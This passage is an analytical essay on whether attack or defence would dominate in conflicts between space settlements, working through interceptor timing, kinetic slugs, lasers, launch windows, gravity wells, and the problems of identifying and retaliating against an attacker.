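An interceptor that flies at 5 km/s and leaves 24 days before impact meets a 20 km/s projectile almost five days before it would hit. If it leaves equally early for a 107 km/s projectile, it meets it only 26 hours before impact, and the velocity change needed to shift the projectile's path by 10 km rises to about 11 cm/s. Stationing interceptors far out in the direction of a likely attack would save much of the travel time, though a neighbour might take them for weapons.

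Founders Pledge concludes that defenders would keep the advantage even in an arms race, because missing is easier than hitting. The argument is sound for unguided asteroids, since the attacker spends years aiming the asteroid and a small push late in its flight makes it miss.

### Tested and proposed ways to stop an asteroid

So far, the DART impactor test is the only mission that has deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that, despite DART, space officials saw no current way to deflect a dangerous asteroid.

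| Method | Evidence | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impactor | DART's test on one asteroid, and missiles that hit satellites | Years if engineers have to build and launch it. Hours or days for a small projectile if interceptors are waiting |
| Nuclear device | No test on an asteroid | Less than for an impactor of equal mass |
| Laser on a nearby spacecraft | Design studies | Travel time plus 1 to 15 years for a 325-metre asteroid |
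| Ion beam, a spacecraft's gravity, or paint that changes how sunlight pushes the asteroid | Design studies | Generally years or decades |

Anti-satellite missiles have hit targets only a few metres long, far smaller than DART's, but those satellites followed predictable orbits. An interceptor would have to hit a slug a metre wide at several times the speed.

A nuclear device could deflect a projectile from a distance, because its radiation would vaporize some of the surface and the escaping vapour would push the rest away. A 300-kiloton warhead releases over 100,000 times the energy of DART's impact, so it could work with much less warning. One explosion could also affect several projectiles at once. In empty space, each square metre facing the explosion from 10 km away would receive about one megajoule, probably enough to ruin exposed sensors but not to stop a solid slug.

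The laser in the table comes from *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (Lubin, Hughes and colleagues, 2016). A spacecraft about 10 km from the asteroid would heat small spots to around 3,000 K, and the vaporized rock would push the asteroid as rocket exhaust pushes a rocket. The basic version would use 100 kilowatts from solar panels to produce 35 kilowatts of laser light. Lubin and colleagues call directed energy "a viable option" and superior in many ways to other methods, but nobody has flown such a mission.

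Their laser would work quickly on a small object. A ten-metre stone weighs about 34,000 times less than a 325-metre asteroid of the same density, so the laser would need between 15 minutes and four hours to change the stone's speed by the same amount. But the spacecraft carrying it has to fly alongside the stone, and matching speed with a projectile approaching at 20 km/s takes a delta-v of at least 20 km/s. A chemical rocket would have to start at 85 times its final mass, and more efficient ion engines would take months. A larger laser that worked from a distance would not need to match speed, provided its beam stayed narrow enough over that range.

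### Steering, swarms and decoys

If a projectile can steer, the defender loses most of the advantage of pushing it off course early. A one-tonne slug needs 17 kg of ordinary rocket propellant for a delta-v of 50 m/s. If a defender moves it 10 km off course ten days before impact, the slug can correct the error with 1.2 cm/s, and could do so more than 4,000 times. Founders Pledge considers course correction and still concludes that the defender has the advantage, because the area outside the target is always larger. But the outcome depends on who can make the last correction. An attacker steering an asteroid may run out of propellant because it is so hard to move. A slug can keep correcting until just before impact, so the defender has to destroy it or disable its steering.

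Several projectiles that arrive together strain even a good defense. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of success and the defender sends one against each of 20 slugs, the chance of stopping them all is $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent. Sending two interceptors per slug raises the chance to 82 percent, but it falls to 37 percent if there are 100 slugs. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a flaw in the tracking system could make every interceptor miss.

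An attacker could add decoys, such as metal-coated balloons the size of a slug. Most settlements have no atmosphere to slow light decoys and expose the real projectiles, as Earth's would in a nuclear attack. But sunlight would separate the balloons from the slugs if the flight were long enough. Near Earth's orbit, it would push a 100-gram balloon a metre wide about 130 km off course in a day and 13,000 km in ten days, while a one-tonne slug would hardly move. The attacker would therefore have to make the balloons heavier or release them in the last hours, since a balloon would drift only about 230 metres in one hour.

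Breaking a projectile apart helps the defender only if it happens early. Suppose the pieces of a ten-metre stone spread out evenly at up to 10 m/s. If the stone breaks up a day before impact, less than half a kilogram would hit a target one kilometre across. If it breaks up ten minutes before impact, about nine tonnes would hit, and if it breaks up one minute before, more than two thirds of the stone would hit. Pieces that miss may hit a neighbouring settlement.

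An attacker could also break up a projectile on purpose. One tonne would make 100,000 ten-gram pellets, too many for interceptors to stop. Spread over a square kilometre, they would average one per ten square metres. At 20 km/s, each would carry as much energy as half a kilogram of TNT. A thick radiation shield would stop them, but exposed solar panels and radiators would take thousands of hits.

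### Moving the habitat

A habitat in free space can dodge an attack, unlike a base on Mars or Ceres. The Stanford torus is 1.8 km wide and weighs roughly 10 million tonnes with its shield. Moving it 2 km in ten days would take only 54 newtons of thrust, about the weight of a 5.5 kg object on Earth, and about 10 tonnes of chemical propellant. With ten minutes' warning, the same move would take the thrust of three Saturn V moon rockets and nearly 15,000 tonnes of propellant. The engines would also have to push the ring and its separate shield together, because a shield pushed that hard on its own would close the 1.8-metre gap between them and hit the ring in about 18 seconds.

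The habitat might not need any warning to avoid unguided projectiles. A slug that takes ten days to arrive has to be aimed at where the habitat will be in ten days. If the operators shift the habitat by a couple of kilometres at unpredictable times and in random directions, the attacker has to scatter slugs over every place the habitat might reach. These shifts would use about 370 tonnes of propellant a year, at 10 tonnes every ten days, or less than a sixth of that with ion engines.

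The torus could not dodge a guided slug while the slug's steering works. To change its speed by 50 m/s, the torus would need about 110,000 tonnes of propellant, while the slug would need only 17 kg. But if the defenders can disable the slug's sensors or thrusters a few days before impact, the torus could avoid it by moving a kilometre or two.

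## Which orbits and distances favour the attacker or the defender?

The time a defender has to act depends on the distance between the two parties, and most distances in the solar system keep changing. In the table below, a low-energy transfer follows half of an ellipse that touches both orbits, which is usually the direct route that uses the least propellant. The last column assumes a straight flight at 100 km/s, slightly slower than the very fast asteroid in Founders Pledge's example.

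| | Distance | Light delay, one way | Low-energy transfer | Travel time at 100 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground to low Earth orbit** | 200–2,000 km | Under 0.01 seconds | 45–55 minutes | 2–20 seconds |
| **Earth to the Moon** | 356,000–407,000 km | 1.2–1.4 seconds | 5 days | About an hour |
| **Earth to Mars** | 55–401 million km | 3–22 minutes | 8.5 months | 6–46 days |
| **Mars to Ceres, in the asteroid belt** | 190–640 million km | 10–36 minutes | 19 months | 22–74 days |
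| **Earth to Jupiter** | 630–930 million km | 35–52 minutes | 2.7 years | 73–107 days |
| **Earth to Neptune** | 4.3–4.6 billion km | 4.0–4.3 hours | 31 years | 1.4–1.5 years |

The figures for Ceres, Jupiter and Neptune come from average orbits. No existing rocket could launch a heavy projectile at 100 km/s. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s would need a starting mass more than four billion times its final mass. A one-tonne slug at 100 km/s would hit with the energy of 1.2 kilotons of TNT.

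On Earth, distance generally helps the defender because the attacker has to move forces and supplies across it. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (Goodman, 2024) lists this among the accepted ways geography affects the offense-defense balance, along with rough terrain and places to hide. The reasoning applies less well in space, where a projectile can coast without using propellant. From low Earth orbit, a projectile needs a delta-v of about 3.1 km/s to reach the Moon and 3.6 km/s to reach Mars, which is at least 140 times farther away. In space, distance helps the defender mainly by giving it time to respond and by weakening beams.

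### Launch windows

A low-energy transfer works only if the target is at the far end of the ellipse when the projectile gets there. Mars moves about 136 degrees around the Sun during the 8.5-month flight from Earth, so it has to be 44 degrees ahead of Earth at launch. The interval $S$ between such launch windows depends on the two orbital periods:

$$\frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}$$

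Earth orbits the Sun in 12 months and Mars in 22.6 months, so a launch window between them opens about every 26 months. Mars and Ceres have one every 38 months. Windows are rarest between bodies with similar orbital periods, because the faster one takes a long time to gain a lap on the other. Between Ceres and Vesta, another large asteroid, windows are about 17 years apart.

Mars is about 160 million km from Earth when the launch window opens, and the two planets come closest about three months later. Lasers would be strongest at that point, and messages would take the least time. Projectiles and beams are therefore most dangerous at different times.

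Launch windows also favour Earth over Mars. Assuming circular orbits, Mars's minimum-energy window for launching towards Earth opens 67 days before Earth's window for launching towards Mars. If Mars launches in its window, Earth's window opens while the Martian projectile is still more than six months away. If Earth launches in its window, Mars has to wait 23 months for its next one, long after the impact. Mars would have the same advantage over Ceres, because a slug from Mars would arrive after 19 months and Ceres's next window would open 31 months after the launch.

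A settlement could avoid this timetable by using more propellant. A weapon can burn all its propellant to arrive sooner because, unlike a freighter, it doesn't need to save any for braking at its destination. At 100 km/s, paths are nearly straight and launch windows hardly matter. Settlements could also put weapons into orbit around the Sun long before any dispute, so that some were always well placed. But with chemical rockets and no weapons already in orbit, the settlement closer to the Sun could strike at a moment when the other had no way to strike back without using a lot of propellant.

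Defenders would know to watch most carefully during a launch window, but most ordinary freight would leave in the same few weeks, so a hostile launch would be hidden in the heaviest traffic. The freight would also be vulnerable, because an enemy would know years ahead when most cargo ships were due to travel. Nautilus suggests that the distances and energy needed would make a full assault on another world difficult, and that enemies would instead cut off supplies, bomb cargo ships and jam radio signals.

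Al Globus raises these changing distances as an objection to Deudney in The Space Review. He points out that France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between Earth and Mars varies more than sevenfold. He adds that we have little or no experience of how such relationships affect politics, and that Deudney doesn't explain how theories developed on Earth would have to change. Globus is right that this is a gap. A balance between Mars and Ceres that looked stable one year could look quite different 19 months later, even if neither settlement had built anything.

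### Who holds the high ground?

The strategist Everett Dolman argues that a spacecraft higher in a gravity well has an advantage over one lower down, much as troops on a hill do over troops in a valley. The difficulty of leaving each body supports the comparison. The last column below is calculated with the rocket equation, assuming an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s and no air resistance.

| Body | Escape speed | Energy to escape | Starting mass for each kilogram that escapes |
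|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 63 MJ/kg | 12 kg |
| Mars | 5.0 km/s | 13 MJ/kg | 3.0 kg |
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.8 MJ/kg | 1.7 kg |
| Ceres | 0.5 km/s | 0.13 MJ/kg | 1.1 kg |

Ceres has the advantage over Mars when the two fire at each other along the same low-energy ellipse. A slug must leave Ceres at 2.9 km/s, and it hits Mars at 6.0 km/s. These speeds are reversed for a slug fired from Mars, so Mars needs twice the starting mass for each slug, and each hits with less than a quarter of the energy of a slug from Ceres.

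Deudney argues that shallow gravity wells favour the attacker, and that Earth, which has the deepest well of any rocky body in the solar system, is both easy to hit and hard to defend. A mass launched from the Moon speeds up as it falls towards Earth, while anything Earth sent back would first have to climb out of Earth's well.

Roy (2020), in *Dark Skies*, a review of Deudney's book, describes a related claim that whoever had unchallenged military control of Earth orbit, the "ultimate high ground", could dictate to every country below. Roy doubts this because nuclear weapons can reach their targets without passing through space, so a country that had lost control of orbit could still threaten the victor.

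The Sun's gravity well is far deeper than any planet's, and settlements farther from the Sun are higher in it. A settlement near Neptune could cancel a projectile's orbital speed of 5.4 km/s and let it fall toward the Sun. The projectile would cross Earth's orbit at about 51 km/s relative to Earth, with some 300 times the energy of an equal mass of TNT. But the fall would take 29 years, and a small early error would make the projectile miss by a huge distance unless it could steer. Globus expects anyone on Earth to see a hostile force from the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, well before it became a direct threat.

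Earth also has advantages that escape speeds don't reflect. Its large mass gives it a deep gravity well but also lets it hold an atmosphere, which removes most of the energy of small projectiles. Earth has eight billion people and thousands of cities and factories, so an attacker would have to hit it many times to stop it from retaliating. Nautilus expects Earth to act as the solar system's capital because it is the largest rocky planet and everyone's place of origin. Roy thinks settlements will probably have to import plants, animals and microbes from Earth periodically.

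Earth's industry could also lift large masses out of the planet's gravity well. Lifting a million tonnes takes at least 17 terawatt-hours, about 0.06 percent of the electricity the world generates in a year. Real rockets waste much of their energy and cost far more than their fuel, but they get cheaper as an economy builds more of them. Earth could also store weapons in high orbits years in advance, where they would need much less energy to escape its gravity.

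Deep gravity wells therefore matter most between settlements with similar economies, such as Mars and Ceres. They matter less as weapons get faster. At 100 km/s, Earth's gravity would add only about one percent to a projectile's energy. A habitat in free space has almost no gravity to speed up an incoming projectile, but it also lacks the protection of rock or air.

### How far a laser stays dangerous

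Light spreads even in a perfect vacuum. A mirror of diameter $D$ that focuses light of wavelength $\lambda$ on a target at distance $L$ makes a bright spot with a radius of

$$r = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}$$

About 84 percent of the light falls within this radius, and the rest falls in faint rings around it. The attacker can make the spot smaller only by using a larger mirror, a shorter wavelength or a shorter range.

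Suppose a laser has an output of 100 megawatts, a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a 10-metre mirror.

| Range | Radius of the spot | Strength compared with local sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 12 cm | Over a million times |
| Earth to the Moon | 47 m | About nine times |
| Earth to Mars, closest approach | 7 km | About a thousandth |

At 1,000 km the beam could burn through metal. Fired from Earth orbit at the Moon, it could ruin sensors, overheat radiators and damage solar panels, although a buried base would lose only its exposed equipment. At Mars the beam would be too weak to feel, even when the planet is closest to Earth. When Mars is farthest away, the beam would be 54 times weaker than at closest approach, and the Sun would be almost directly between the two planets.

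With a mirror 1.4 km wide, the attacker could make the same 47-metre spot at Mars's closest approach that the 10-metre mirror makes at the Moon's distance. But the attacker would see the target as it was three minutes ago, and the light would take another three minutes to arrive. In those six minutes, a small spacecraft accelerating at a thousandth of Earth's gravity could move more than 600 metres from its predicted position. At the Moon's distance, the delay is so short that it could move only about 3 cm. A large habitat accelerates too slowly to dodge either beam.

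Distance weakens the attacker's laser much more than the defender's. An attacker on Earth has to focus a beam across the whole distance to Mars, while a defender on Mars can wait until a projectile is 1,000 km away. With identical lasers and mirrors, the defender's beam would then be about three billion times as intense at its target. Two settlements orbiting the same planet would not have this protection, because each could use its defensive laser to attack the other, and neither could tell from the other's mirror whether it was meant for attack or defence.

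### The argument about Earth orbit

States already have weapons for attacking spacecraft in Earth orbit, so strategists can argue about real prices. Many think attack is much easier than defense there because satellites follow predictable paths, have nowhere to hide and can carry little armour.

Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, gives three reasons for thinking that the advantage of attack is growing. The first is cost. A new GPS satellite costs about $497 million, and worldwide service needs at least 24, or $11.9 billion worth. Yet experimenters jammed a GPS-guided drone at close range with a $420 radio, and Goodman estimates that amplifying the signal to a useful military range would cost only tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to destroy one of its own satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with a missile.

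Goodman's second reason is mobility, which usually helps attackers more than defenders. The price of a heavy launch to low orbit in the United States fell from $11,600 per kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018, and satellites that can refuel will be able to manoeuvre more often. His third reason is better tracking, which leaves defenders fewer places to hide. He argues that tracking does not rule out surprise, because a known satellite can carry a weapon that the defender doesn't know about.

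The GPS comparison is weaker than it looks, because the jammer affects one region while the $11.9 billion pays for worldwide service. Goodman also treats the spread of anti-satellite weapons as evidence of an international consensus that offense dominates. But governments can be wrong about offense dominance even when they agree on it, as they were before 1914.

Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, draws on military theory to reach a similar conclusion, that space favours the attacker. Carl von Clausewitz thought defense was the stronger form of war, but Kleitz argues that his reasons came from fighting on land, where defenders are close to their supplies and can hide and fortify their positions, while attackers tend to weaken as they advance. In Kleitz's view, space is so transparent and remote that it removes the defender's advantages and much of the attacker's weakness. Kleitz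 therefore argues that a party under attack should counterattack at once, in a "parallel offensive". Kleitz acknowledges that an offensive advantage could increase the incentive to strike first, but does not think it makes war inevitable.

The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* draws the opposite lesson from Clausewitz. He described defense as waiting for the blow in a position the defender has chosen and prepared. In orbit, preparation would mean hardening satellites, spreading their functions among many spacecraft, deceiving the enemy and keeping forces ready to counterattack. The article also cites Dolman's high ground as a defensive advantage. Height helps whoever got there first, so Deudney can use it to argue for attackers and The Space Review for defenders. The article concedes that the systems now in orbit cannot exploit the strength of defense, so its argument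 is about what a well-prepared defender could achieve.

Townsend explains much of the disagreement by separating three levels. For a single satellite, offense has a strong advantage, since "the bullet is always cheaper than the target". For a constellation of satellites that work together, the balance is about neutral and depends on how many satellites there are and how easily the owner can replace them. For a country's overall ability to use space, the balance slightly favours defense. An attacker would have to stop signals that can switch to other satellites, many of them commercial, and might draw in a neutral party by hitting the wrong satellite. But some satellites, particularly those that warn of nuclear missiles, have no commercial substitute.

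Van Son's *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* compares the cost of a satellite in a very large constellation with the cost of shooting it down. SpaceX's Starlink internet network had 3,271 satellites at the time. Each cost at most about $500,000 to build and $1.34 million for its share of a launch, or about $1.84 million in total. The missile that the United States used to shoot down a satellite in 2008 costs about $9.5 million. An attacker would therefore spend at least five times what the satellite cost, and users on the ground would connect to another one.

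Van Son and Goodman both base their arguments on the 2008 shot, which cost much less than a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars but more than a Starlink satellite. Goodman counts the cost of the whole operation, and by his figure the shot would cost 22 to 33 times as much as a Starlink satellite, an even worse ratio for the attacker than Van Son's. However, Van Son leaves out cyberattacks, and Goodman says that some military missions cannot move to swarms of small satellites. Goodman also uses "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defense, so he and Townsend could agree on nearly all the facts and still describe the balance differently.

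Settlements could apply Van Son's argument by spreading their sensors, relays and interceptors among many cheap spacecraft. They could not protect people in the same way, because if one of 25 small habitats fails, its occupants die even if the other 24 carry on. A single large habitat is more like the expensive satellite of 2008. Kleitz's argument also changes on the Moon or Mars, where settlers can fortify themselves with soil and have supplies nearby.

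Townsend could leave geography out of his comparison because orbital mechanics constrains every country on Earth in nearly the same way. The largest exception he considers is the latitude of a launch site. A Soyuz rocket can carry 22 percent more to geosynchronous orbit from French Guiana than from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, a difference he judges too small to affect the military balance. A theory of war between settlements would have to include geography, because between Mars and Ceres one side would need twice the starting mass of the other for every slug, and its slugs would deliver far less energy.

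### Would distance make defense dominant?

In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made the broadest argument that space favours the defender. He considered a war between two civilizations that each use the energy of an entire galaxy. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours has retold the argument as a wargame between neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, assuming known physics and two sides that have already invented everything useful.

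The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

- **Lasers.** Collectors around billions of stars could power beams of $10^{35}$ watts, enough to tear Earth apart in about a millisecond. No warning is possible, because the beam travels as fast as any signal about it. But the attacker aims with an image that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets but not habitats that move at random.
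- **Fast projectiles.** These can steer as they approach. At 90 percent of the speed of light, however, they arrive about 250,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender can blind their sensors with lasers and push them aside for far less energy than the attacker spent on accelerating them.
- **Invasion fleets.** Ships that intend to stay have to brake, which is expensive and visible for thousands of years. They would then face a defender with all its industry nearby.

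A careful defender would spread its population among billions of mobile habitats, build many overlapping sensor networks and keep enough hidden weapons to retaliate. The attacker would then spend more than it could gain by conquest. Wiblin notes two exceptions: an attacker who values destruction for its own sake and a young civilization that has not yet spread out.

An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to the physics and concludes that defense probably wins anyway. One of its main objections is that Millidge's lasers, with mirrors about 1,000 km wide, could not stay focused over 2.5 million light-years as claimed. At a wavelength of 1 micrometre, the beam would spread to a radius of nearly 30 million km.

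The objection is sound, but the page exaggerates it by saying the mirror would have to be $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ metres wide. Its own formula gives a width of about $10^{11}$ metres, less than the distance from Earth to the Sun, for a spot 300 km in radius. Building an array that wide would be extraordinary, though perhaps not for a civilization that encloses stars.

The page also objects that an array spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because no signal travels faster than light. It could not change targets quickly, though an attacker could still schedule its first shots long in advance. Another objection is that black holes, which Millidge suggests as shields, bend light and can focus it on whatever lies behind them.

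Its argument that deflection would take too much energy is less persuasive. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile sideways at 25 m/s would take about $10^{20}$ joules. Even if that is right, the defender would need only about a millionth of the energy the attacker used to bring the projectile to 90 percent of the speed of light.

The page also raises the more basic problem that Millidge assumes two equally advanced opponents. A stronger or better-prepared attacker might win even if defense takes fewer resources than attack when the two sides are equal. Nobody can test any of this, and the argument rests entirely on physics and on guesses about how such civilizations would behave.

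Within one solar system, several of its premises fail:

| | Neighbouring galaxies | Earth and Mars |
|---|---|---|
| **Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives** | 5 million years | 6–45 minutes |
| **Warning of a projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light** | About 250,000 years | 20 seconds to 2.5 minutes |
| **Targets** | Billions of habitats that move at random | A few settlements, most of them fixed to a planet or moon |
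| **Power for defensive lasers** | Whole stars | A settlement's power plants |

Nobody can build a projectile that fast, and slower weapons would restore much of the lost warning time. A defender on Mars who saw the launch of a 100 km/s projectile would have at least six days to respond. Two other parts of the argument still hold, though in a weaker form. Deflecting an unguided projectile still takes much less effort than launching it, and an invading force still has to brake.

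The premise that settlements are dispersed is the hardest to satisfy in the solar system. The orbits of Mars and Ceres are predictable for far longer than any war would last, so an attacker could aim at a base on either of them years ahead. Wiblin warns that people are most vulnerable while they are clustered on a few predictable bodies, such as Earth and Mars. Early settlements in the solar system would be clustered in this way.

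Free-space habitats could be harder to hit, because they can change their orbits at random. By the drift rule for asteroids, a habitat that changed its speed by 1 m/s would be about 95,000 km from its predicted position a year later. A habitat as heavy as the Stanford torus would need about 2,200 tonnes of chemical propellant to do this. But an attacker could still see the habitat and follow it with a guided slug. A telescope able to find a ten-metre stone 15 million km from Ceres could see an object the size of the torus anywhere between Mars and Ceres.

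Of the regions in the first table, Earth-Moon space is the most dangerous for a fragile settlement. A slug arrives within days, lasers still work at these distances, and neither side has to wait years for a launch window. From Mars outwards, beams from another planet are weak and ordinary projectiles take months or years to arrive, so a settlement with good sensors and interceptors has an advantage over an equally rich attacker on another world. It does not have this advantage over a rival on a nearby asteroid or in orbit around the same planet.

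## Could a struck settlement identify its attacker and strike back?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* argues that a stalemate like the nuclear one could not hold in space, because surprise attacks would be easy, defense would be nearly useless and the attacker would be hard to identify. Threats to retaliate would therefore deter nobody, and Branwen calls pre-emptive strikes "nigh-guaranteed".

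Branwen starts from four features of nuclear weapons that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War. An attacker could hit many places at once, each blow was devastating, no defense could stop it, and the victim would see it too late to respond. Branwen thinks all four would apply even more strongly in space. He sees ways to preserve a second strike, such as a dormant fleet that retaliates when the regular broadcasts from home stop. But the victim would have to know who attacked. Satellites can trace a missile to the country that launched it, and isotopes in the fallout can be used to identify who made a bomb. A rock from the victim's own Kuiper Belt would carry no such signature. An attacker could also steal a body from a second star system and throw it at a third, which would then punish the wrong party.

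Most of his examples are interstellar, and the worst is a moon that arrives at nearly the speed of light. His point about devastation applies well to settlements too, since a few one-tonne slugs might kill everyone in a small dome. Simultaneous attack is harder because targets in the solar system lie at different distances. Some weapons would have to leave weeks or months before others to arrive at the same time, and the first launch could warn everyone.

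On defense, Branwen is less certain than his conclusion suggests. He grants that a planet can dig in, dump heat into its oceans and build larger lasers than any ship could carry. But an asteroid could carry lasers too, and would only have to last until impact. He says he can't tell which side would win. He also argues that shattering an incoming body achieves nothing, because all its mass keeps coming. That is true only if the body is shattered just before impact, since the fragments of one broken up days earlier would mostly miss a settlement.

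Whether a victim gets any warning depends mainly on speed. Light from a launch travels at speed $c$ and the weapon at speed $v$, so over a distance $d$ the defender has at most

$$W = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{d}{c}$$

Mars and Ceres are typically about 190 million km apart when they pass each other. A projectile crossing that distance in a straight line at 5 km/s would allow about 440 days of warning, but one at 90 percent of the speed of light would allow only 70 seconds. A rock falling from the Kuiper Belt would take about 29 to 72 years, unless the attacker sped it up. Although a coasting rock is hard to see, a powerful engine is easy to detect. Branwen himself says telescopes could spot a Space Shuttle's launch from beyond Pluto's orbit.

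Very fast weapons also need room to accelerate. To reach 12 percent of the speed of light over the same 190 million km, a weapon would have to accelerate at almost 350 times Earth's gravity. An attacker could instead start the run far outside the planets' orbits, with an engine that burned for months or years. In *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on deterrence between civilizations around different stars, Korhonen (2013) roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect the heat of a probe at that speed 12 to 24 hours before impact, though he expects a deliberate attacker to hide it better.

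### Retaliating before impact

A settlement can still retaliate if its weapons get away before the attack arrives, even if nothing on the ground survives. Counting from the enemy's launch, this requires

$$T_{\text{flight}} > t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{launch}}$$

The retaliatory weapons only have to leave in time, not arrive, but they must not need guidance from home afterwards.

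Suppose somebody pushes a ten-metre rock onto a 300-day course to Ceres. If nobody notices the push, a telescope might first find it 35 days before impact. In a second example, a habitat fires a 3 km/s projectile at another habitat 1,000 km away in orbit around the same body. The other delays in this table are invented.

| | Asteroid, push seen | Asteroid, push missed | Strike in orbit, people decide | Strike in orbit, computer decides |
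|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight time** | 300 days | 300 days | 5.6 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| **Detect** | 1 day | 265 days | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| **Attribute** | 30 days | 30 days | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| **Decide** | 10 days | 10 days | 5 minutes | 0.1 minutes |
| **Launch** | 20 days | 20 days | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| **Time to spare** | 239 days | 25 days too late | 2.9 minutes too late | 2 minutes |

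In the first case, thin domes don't change the outcome. Ceres could have all its launchers in one exposed place and still fire everything months before the stone arrived. A settlement that could not survive a single hit can therefore still retaliate if the weapon coming at it is slow and visible.

Concealment removes most of that time. In the second case, Ceres could just manage to strike back if it decided within three days and kept its launchers ready to fire within one day. High speed has the same effect, and in the orbital case the habitat can strike back only if the decision is fully automated. American nuclear crews had more time than the habitat would, with about 20 minutes to determine whether an alarm was real, according to Make's *Project Orion*.

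### Tracing the attacker

Astronomers can calculate a coasting projectile's past path. If they misjudge its speed by 1 m/s, its calculated position 300 days earlier will be wrong by tens of thousands of kilometres. Mars and Ceres are always more than 100 million km apart, so even a rough track can show which of them a projectile came from. Steering would hide little, because a change of 50 m/s soon after launch would shift the apparent origin by only a few million kilometres.

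The method is much less reliable for telling neighbours apart. If two habitats are a few thousand kilometres apart in the same orbit, a small course correction could make a slug from one appear to come from the other. The slug's orbit also shows only where it was released, not who released it. Somebody might have hijacked the launcher there, or released the slug from a passing freighter.

Early estimates of an object's path are uncertain too. Soon after the discovery of 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 70 metres wide, astronomers put its chance of hitting Earth as high as 2.8 percent. Data from other telescopes later reduced the estimate to 0.001 percent, as the science writer Philip Ball recounts. A settlement that retaliated on its first calculation could attack someone over an object that would have missed.

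Redirecting an asteroid requires sending equipment to it, and others may see the spacecraft or notice the changed orbit. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) reports that DART changed the speed of Didymos and Dimorphos around the Sun by 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second, the first human-made change of this kind to be measured. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun* gives the same change as 370 metres per year. An attacker with ten years to wait would need to change an asteroid's speed by 20 cm/s, about 17,000 times as much.

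But those researchers knew when and where to look. They used radar and 22 observations of the asteroids passing in front of stars between October 2022 and March 2025. A hostile push on one of the many small, uncatalogued asteroids might go unnoticed. If the attacker found the asteroid first, nobody else would have an earlier orbit for comparison.

Whether an attacker could pass the impact off as natural depends on the size of the projectile and the target. Heppenheimer expected a natural one-ton boulder to hit a space colony once in 250 million years. Even if settlers put the chance of a deliberate attack at only one in 10,000 per year, an attack would be 25,000 times as likely an explanation. Pellets of a gram or two are more deniable because natural ones hit large habitats every few decades. An asteroid aimed at Earth is also more deniable because Earth is a far larger target for natural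 impacts. Claiming an accident, such as a freighter that failed to brake, would be a better excuse. None of these disguises would help an attacker who wanted to coerce anyone, because the victim has to know who is making the threat.

A corrupt tracking organization could hide an attack or invent one. Globus proposes using several independent organizations, which would work against both. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of controlling each of three networks, it has a 0.1 percent chance of controlling all three. This assumes that the networks are independent, which they would not be if they shared software or a catalogue. Some of the networks could be small. Amateurs made many of the DART observations, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA's Asteroid-Smashing DART Mission Changed a Space Rock's Orbit Around the Sun*. If every network published its raw observations, a settlement could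 check an accusation before acting on it.

The 2009 *Space and Defense* study of satellite attacks lists the difficulty of identifying an attacker as one reason retaliation is a weaker threat in space than it was in the Cold War. It adds that uncertainty can also deter, because an attacker who cannot estimate the chance of success is less likely to try.

### The odds of escaping punishment

Korhonen tries to put a number on that uncertainty. An attacker escapes punishment only if it has identified all the essential targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party to fear. The chance of punishment is then

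$$P_{\text{punished}} = 1 - P_{\text{identified}} \times P_{\text{hit}} \times P_{\text{destroyed}} \times P_{\text{no third party}}$$

An attacker who is 95 percent sure of each still faces an 18.5 percent chance of punishment, and one who is 90 percent sure faces a 34 percent chance. Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 percent of what an attacker has may be enough to deter it, extrapolating from a judgement that the ability to destroy ten cities would deter the United States or Russia.

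The formula overstates the risk because it counts every failure as a successful reprisal, even though survivors may have no launcher or may not know who attacked them. It also fits attacks between distant stars better than attacks between settlements in the solar system. Korhonen's attacker relies on information that is at least 400 years old when its weapons arrive, while an attacker on Mars could observe Ceres with a delay of minutes and send updates to its weapons in flight. If that raised each probability in the formula to 99 percent, the chance of reprisal would fall to about 4 percent.

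Survivors and witnesses, however, are more dangerous to an attacker within one solar system than between stars. Korhonen argues that even 5,000 survivors could repopulate a planet and become a threat again in little more than 700 years. At his growth rate of 1 percent, they would take about 1,400 years to reach seven billion people. Survivors on Ceres could strike back without waiting for their population to recover if one launch crew were still alive, and other settlements would have seen the attack within hours.

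### Keeping a retaliatory force alive

Before anyone had been to space, American officers were looking for a way to base a force there that could survive a first strike. In January 1958 the air force general Homer Boushey called the Moon "a retaliation base of unequaled advantage", according to The Space Review's *Nuking the site from orbit*. He argued that the Soviet Union would have to fire at the Moon at least two days before attacking the United States, or face retaliation from the Moon about 48 hours after the attack. He added that launches towards the Moon "could not escape detection", according to the longer extract in *The War Rocket*.

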